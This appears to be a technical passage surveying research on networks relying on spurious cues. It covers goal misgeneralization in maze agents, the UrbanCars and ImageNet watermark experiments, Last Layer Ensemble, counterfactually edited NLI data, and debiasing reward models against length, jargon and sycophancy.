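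The adversary cannot vary a property that is the same in every level the generator can make. If the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is, a mouse that looks for yellow has the same regret in every level as one that looks for cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in such an environment may cause goal misgeneralization. For the mouse that looks for yellow, α is zero in every possible level, so the adversary would find no regret, which a designer could mistake for evidence that the agent has learned the intended goal.

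In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape, although the training reward had not required either preference.

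Brown and Young also trained some agents a second time, with a different goal object. These agents were still partly attracted to features of the first object, even when the second had none of them. This matters to a designer who wants to repair an existing agent after discovering a proxy late. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the adversary from the start of training, so their results do not show whether it would remove a goal the agent had already learned.

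They expect regret-based training to become more useful as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare levels that expose a proxy. That is plausible if the adversary can freely construct new situations and estimate regret well. But if it is limited to the same generator, even a more capable adversary would never produce cheese of another colour.

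The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, which the group state as an assumption. Designers usually check a reward function in common situations, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed in unusual ones. Suppose a programming mistake gives the reward for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high regret in those levels, and the adversary will select them more often. A mistake that affects one level in 1,000 might have little influence under ordinary randomization, but regret-based selection could make those levels a large part of the training and teach the mouse to ignore the cheese.

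## Reliance on other cues after one is removed

When a fix removes one correlated cue, the network may rely on another instead, as the learner in the cats and elephants example did with the watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by measuring the same networks' reliance on several cues before and after a fix. (They are not the Li and colleagues who labelled pictures by both shape and texture.)

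### Cars with two misleading cues

The group built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cut-out cars onto background photographs and adding a second object to the right of each car. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickups and vans. City backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds are forest, field and desert roads. The second object is something like a fire hydrant or stop sign for the city, and a cow, horse or sheep for the country.

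In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match the car in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither does in only 0.25%, or 20 pictures.

The test set contains all combinations equally often. Li and colleagues compared the network's accuracy on pictures with misleading cues to its accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 97.6% accuracy on that mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

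The group then tried methods that use labels for the misleading cues. With labels for the background only, the loss from a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4, depending on the method. With labels for the object only, the loss from a misleading background rose from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2. With labels for both cues, both losses fell.

Other methods must infer which pictures contain a misleading cue, usually from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, they matched each cue in about 71%. Fixes based on mistakes from the first pass reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background but increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object. Fixes based on mistakes from the second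 pass had the opposite effect.

### Whether the network relies more on the second cue

A larger loss of accuracy does not necessarily mean more reliance on a cue. The table compares ordinary training with domain-independent training, which uses shared features but fits a separate classifier for each kind of background. The accuracy when both cues are right was calculated from the published losses and the proportions in the training set.

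| Training | Both cues right | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Domain-independent, with background labels | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |

A misleading object lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 13 percentage points when the background is right and by 54 when it is wrong, an average of 33. After the fix, it lowers accuracy by about 28 points in either case, so by this measure the network relies on the object slightly less than before. When only the object is misleading, accuracy still fell from 86.5% to 67.7%, because the background no longer helps to outweigh the object.

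Alavi gives a general account of this effect. In his linear model with unlimited data, randomizing one cue leaves the influence of every other cue unchanged. For a given group of pictures, let M be the influence of the intended cue, plus that of the other cues that are right, minus that of the cues that mislead. If a correct cue with influence s is randomized, the network starts to misclassify the group exactly when

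0 < M ≤ s

Suppose the car has an influence of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object is misleading, M is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the network is right. Without the background's influence, M is 3 − 4 = −1, and the network is wrong, although the object's influence is still 4.

Alavi's experiments with deep networks mostly fit this account. In the pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues, he examined 512 cases in which one more cue was randomized. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. In a version with eight cues, he randomized four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading cues were among the other four. But accuracy also fell by 8.5 points in groups where the theory predicted no change. He attributes this to pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise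 and the lost cue had supplied the right answer.

The same calculation can distinguish between the two explanations for the other methods tested on UrbanCars. In the next table, a cue's average effect is the accuracy lost when that cue misleads, averaged over pictures where the other cue is right and pictures where the other cue is wrong. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means accuracy rose. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

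| Method | Loss, background misleads | Loss, object misleads | Loss, both mislead | Average effect of background | Average effect of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 37 | 33 |
| Mixup (blends two pictures) | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 | 33 | 30 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 | 65 | 25 |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 | 39 | 34 |
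| AugMix (chains of simple edits) | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 | 35 | 37 |
| SD (penalises large output scores) | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 | 24 | 13 |
| CF+F (greys out the car or replaces its surroundings with noise) | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 | 18 | 2 |
| LfF (emphasises pictures a biased network gets wrong) | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 | 29 | 36 |
| JTT, first pass (repeats misclassified pictures) | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 | 18 | 23 |
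| JTT, second pass | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 | 36 | 18 |
| EIIL, first pass (infers groups from mistakes) | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 | 13 | 34 |
| EIIL, second pass | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 | 33 | 18 |
| DebiAN (trains a second network to find the cue) | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 | 37 | 33 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 |

CutMix made the network rely more on the background, whose average effect rose from 37 to 65 points. This may be because a pasted piece can show only scenery but still count towards the label of the car in its original image. With the first-pass version of EIIL, the loss from a misleading object more than doubled, but the object's average effect hardly changed. CF+F halved the average effect of the background, although Li and colleagues list it among the methods that amplify reliance on it.

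The methods that use cue labels also give mixed results. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, subsampling discards pictures until all groups are the same size, and DFR retrains only the last layer on a set balanced this way.

| Method | Cues labelled | Loss, background misleads | Loss, object misleads | Loss, both mislead | Average effect of background | Average effect of object |
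|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 18 | 40 |
| Domain-independent | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 | −1 | 28 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 0 | 38 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 28 | 32 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 | 44 | 13 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 | 38 | −1 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 | 64 | 1 |
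| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 | 39 | 28 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 12 | 5 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Subsampling | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 5 | 1 |
| DFR | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 25 | 21 |

Subsampling with object labels raised the average effect of the background from 37 to 64 points, and group DRO raised the effect of whichever cue had no labels by about 7 points. With domain-independent training and DFR, the average effect of the unlabelled cue stayed about the same or fell. Subsampling with one set of labels leaves the network far fewer cars to learn from, only about 800 pictures, and the unlabelled cue still matches the car in 95% of them. With both sets of labels, only 80 pictures remain, and accuracy on the usual mix drops to 71.1%.

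Small differences in these tables mean little, even though the group averaged the results over six training runs, because the 500 test pictures include only about 125 for each combination of right and misleading cues. Percentage points are also an imperfect scale, since a helpful cue can add at most one point to the accuracy of a network that is already right 99% of the time.

Even if the network relies no more on the second cue than before, a designer may have to worry about a larger loss. If the pictures in use resemble the training set, pictures with only one misleading cue are 38 times as common as those with two. Accordingly, domain-independent training with background labels lowered accuracy on the usual mix of pictures from 97.8% to 94.7%, although it greatly improved accuracy in the worst cases.

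### A watermark that ImageNet networks had learned

The cues in UrbanCars are artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an unplanned one in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the category "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the name of a box factory or a contact there. None of the validation photographs of cartons has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation photographs.

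To test for this cue, the group created ImageNet-W by printing a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The models in their main comparison lost 10.7 points on average. Even CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with text, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. The group found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

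The overall drop in accuracy reflects more than reliance on this cue, because the characters also cover part of the object. On average, the watermark raised the probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7-point fall in accuracy. The watermark's wording also matters, since an English one reduced accuracy by 6.4 points and raised carton accuracy by 8. Carton accuracy measures the learned association more directly, but it is based on only 50 photographs, so one photograph changes it by 2 points.

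Li and colleagues compared fixes for reliance on three cues in ImageNet: watermark, texture and background. They measured reliance on texture by the accuracy lost on stylized images and on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other unusual depictions. For background, they compared objects on backgrounds from their own category with objects on random backgrounds. For the results in the table, they retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, so each fix could change how the network weighs its existing features but not the features themselves. Lower figures in the table are better.

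| Training of the last layer | Accuracy lost to watermark | Carton accuracy gained from watermark | Lost on stylized images | Lost on ImageNet-R | Lost with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.19 |
| Mixup | 24.9 | 34 | 68.2 | 55.8 | 5.60 |
| CutMix | 25.8 | 32 | 69.3 | 56.4 | 5.65 |
| Cutout | 25.1 | 32 | 69.4 | 55.9 | 5.35 |
| AugMix | 23.4 | 38 | 68.5 | 54.9 | 5.85 |
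| SD | 26.0 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 5.33 |
| Random watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.34 |
| Stylized images added | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.66 |
| Backgrounds swapped | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.67 |
| LfF | 26.2 | 36 | 69.3 | 56.0 | 5.61 |
| JTT | 26.4 | 32 | 69.5 | 56.3 | 5.55 |
| EIIL | 33.5 | 24 | 66.0 | 61.4 | 6.42 |
| DebiAN | 26.4 | 36 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 5.53 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.82 |

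The group conclude that every existing fix increases reliance on at least one cue. Their table supports this, but many of the increases are tiny. Adding random watermarks to the training photographs sharply reduced reliance on the watermark, left both texture measures unchanged and increased the loss from random backgrounds by only 0.15 points. This comes close to removing one cue without affecting the others. Swapping backgrounds slightly reduced the texture losses as well as the background loss, although the network recognised three more watermarked cartons than before.

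Stylized images could plausibly produce a larger effect, because repainting a photograph preserves the shape of the characters and sometimes makes a faint watermark easier to see. But the evidence for the watermark is inconsistent. Li and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had retrained completely on stylized images. Adding the watermark raised its carton accuracy by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, but lowered its overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.6. The retrained network had a lower starting accuracy, but its loss was also smaller as a share of that accuracy, at 29% compared with 35%.

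A second set of ImageNet photographs gives the opposite result for cartons. The stylized-image network gains 40 points and the ordinary one gains 70, but this set has only ten carton photographs. Across the two sets' 60 carton photographs combined, the watermark helped the stylized-image network on 30 and the ordinary network on 27. This difference is too small to show that stylized training increases reliance on the watermark.

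The results for background are more consistent. With random backgrounds, the stylized-image network lost 7.8 points and the ordinary network lost 5.5. The drop also grew slightly when the group retrained only the last layer. These figures cannot show whether the network learned to use the background more or whether texture had previously made it less susceptible to misleading backgrounds.

Some changes in training reduced all the losses. Mixup lowered every measure in the table, though usually only slightly, when the group trained whole networks instead of just the last layer. CLIP did better than an ordinary network of similar size on every measure, losing 3.7 points with random backgrounds, for example, compared with 6.5. However, the two networks' training data and methods differed in many ways at once.

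### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues thought that one network might struggle to learn from several edits at once if an edit that removes one cue makes another more visible. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, therefore gives each kind of edit its own last layer:

1. The designer lists the misleading cues and chooses an edit for each. For ImageNet, these were random watermarks, painted styles and swapped backgrounds.
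2. All pictures pass through the same feature extractor, the part of the network below the last layer.
3. Separate last layers learn to classify the pictures, one for each kind of edit and one for the unedited originals.
4. A further classifier learns to recognise which edit, if any, a picture has undergone.
5. For a new picture, that classifier's output determines how much weight each last layer gets in the final answer.

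If the last layer for edit d gives category y the score z_d(y), and the further classifier gives that edit the probability P(d), the combined score is

score(y) = Σ_d P(d) · z_d(y)

Suppose the classifier assigns a picture an 80% probability of being stylized and a 20% probability of being an original. If the layer for stylized images gives "cat" a score of 3 and the layer for originals gives it −1, the combined score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. When the feature extractor is trained too, the method prevents this classifier from changing the extractor, because the features might otherwise encode the misleading cues.

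On UrbanCars, the method reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9, while accuracy on the usual mix fell only from 97.6% to 96.7%. The drop was still 43.3 points when the group froze the feature extractor, so the network had to learn new features to get the full benefit. On ImageNet, the method improved all five measures even with a frozen extractor. But the watermark still increased accuracy on cartons by 10 points, and by 28 in a much larger network.

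Much of the improvement comes from editing all three cues. A single last layer trained on the originals and all the edits also improved every measure, with a watermark loss of 6.7 points and a background loss of 5.08. The separate layers reduced the background loss further, to 3.82, and cut the carton gain from 18 points to 10, but did worse on ImageNet-R. Averaging the layers without the classifier raised the watermark loss to 17.8 points.

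The designer must know the number and types of cues in advance, but not which pictures contain them. On UrbanCars, making the edits also requires outlines of the car and the second object. If the designer leaves out a cue, no edit removes it and no last layer is trained to work without it. The layer trained on originals can still use every cue, so the method could fail if a new picture contains a misleading cue but the classifier mistakes the picture for an ordinary one.

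Alavi later removed both cues from UrbanCars without separate last layers, by swapping the background and the object in the training pictures. Accuracy in the worst combination rose from 20.0% to 94.1%, and the accuracy drops for each cue alone and for both together disappeared. In the same experiments, JTT eliminated the drop for the background but increased the drop for the object to 16.4 points. Alavi confirms that partial fixes can make some pictures harder to classify, but in his theory and experiments, accuracy in the worst combination improves or stays the same as the designer covers more cues.

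### Editing sentences so that only the intended feature changes

In text, designers often ask people to edit an example as little as possible so that its label changes, rather than changing a misleading cue and keeping the label. The usual task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, "the children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence produces a contradiction.

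Researchers call such pairs counterfactually augmented data. Each unchanged word appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the answer. The designer therefore doesn't need a list of misleading cues, which is a clear advantage over the fixes for images. But useful words also become uninformative if nobody changes them. The number of children could have decided the answer too, but a model trained only on this pair wouldn't learn to use it.

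Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the problem with a linear model. It has intended features r1, which people edit, intended features r2, which they do not, and misleading features s. In the original examples, all three tend to agree with the label y, with averages of yμ_r1, yμ_r2 and yμ_s. The edit reverses the label and moves r1 by −2yμ_r1, so r1 agrees with the new label. The other features still match the old one, and over the original and edited examples together their correlation with the label is zero:

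weight on r2 = weight on s = 0

The model stops using the misleading features, but it also stops using the intended features that were not edited. Joshi and He prove that its error can then be larger than if it had been trained on the original examples alone. They define error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of a model that uses all the intended features and no misleading ones, on data where the misleading features carry no information. If all features have unit variance and the intended and misleading ones are equally strong overall, training on the originals alone gives an error of about 0.17. Editing all the intended features reduces the error to zero, but editing features that carry only a quarter of the intended signal raises it to 0.30.

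They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with each type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
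| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word replacements improved accuracy on that type of edit but reduced it on all others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements lowered accuracy less, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and used more types of edit, accuracy on sentences from another dataset improved.

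This damage does not always occur. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on examples with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points. The edited examples took the place of only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the model still trained on many originals in which other useful words predicted the answer.

Edited sentences can also strengthen a misleading cue. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", and a larger share of the examples containing negation were contradictions in the edited inference data than in the unedited data. On two sets of examples where negation did not indicate a contradiction, accuracy was lower after training on the edited data than after training on the unedited data (49.6% versus 57.5% on one set, and 55.7% versus 63.3% on the other). Greater reliance on negation is a more likely explanation than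 the loss of a helpful cue, because the edited data made negation more predictive.

The edited data also strengthened the link between shared words and the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. This had no clear effect on behaviour, since models trained on either kind of data were less than 10% accurate on test examples where relying on this link gives the wrong answer.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly reports that edited examples improved performance on new data no more than the same number of unedited ones, and that the edited examples sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. The comparison matters to a designer because writing a new example may take about as long as editing an old one.

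### Correcting the preferences of reward models

A reward model is a language model that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other language models. If it favours long answers regardless of content, a model trained on its scores may learn to be wordy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reliance on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

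They tested each feature on 100 questions, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites, so signs of rewriting alone could not show which had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair. The group measured how often a reward model scored the version with more of the feature higher (its skew) and how often its choice differed from that of the majority of people (its miscalibration).

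Part of the problem came from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time, so the reward models could learn to favour lists even when a list did not improve the answer.

To correct this, the group selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added the feature to the answer people had rejected. They trained four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few ordinary examples. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

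| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The correction clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. The models also favoured long answers less, but their agreement with people about length did not clearly improve. For lists and sycophancy, they may have moved slightly further from people's judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the original models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often.

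These pairs make overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the rejected answer, which teaches the model that it is a sign of a worse answer. This can cancel an existing preference for the feature, but it can also make the model avoid lists even when they are useful. Cue randomization would instead add the feature equally often to preferred and rejected answers, so that it wouldn't predict which answer was preferred.

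The group report each correction's effect only on the feature it targeted, so it is unclear whether a model trained to ignore length began to favour jargon instead. Overall scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, but they could easily stay about the same even if a model shifted from one feature to another.

They also trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each feature. The models had preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and this fell to 45.2%. The figure for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, and the figure for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Correcting one of these features therefore did not prevent improvement in the other two. But they had chosen all three features in advance, and the published results for these jointly trained models do not cover lists or sycophancy.

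According to *DynaCF* (2026), many other methods for correcting reward models also rely on fixed rules or a predefined list of features. To check for displacement, a designer could run the existing tests for all five features on every corrected model. The test pairs would also have to combine features, as on UrbanCars, for example by setting a long, plain answer against a short one full of jargon. Otherwise, a stronger preference for jargon could reflect only the loss of an offsetting preference for length.
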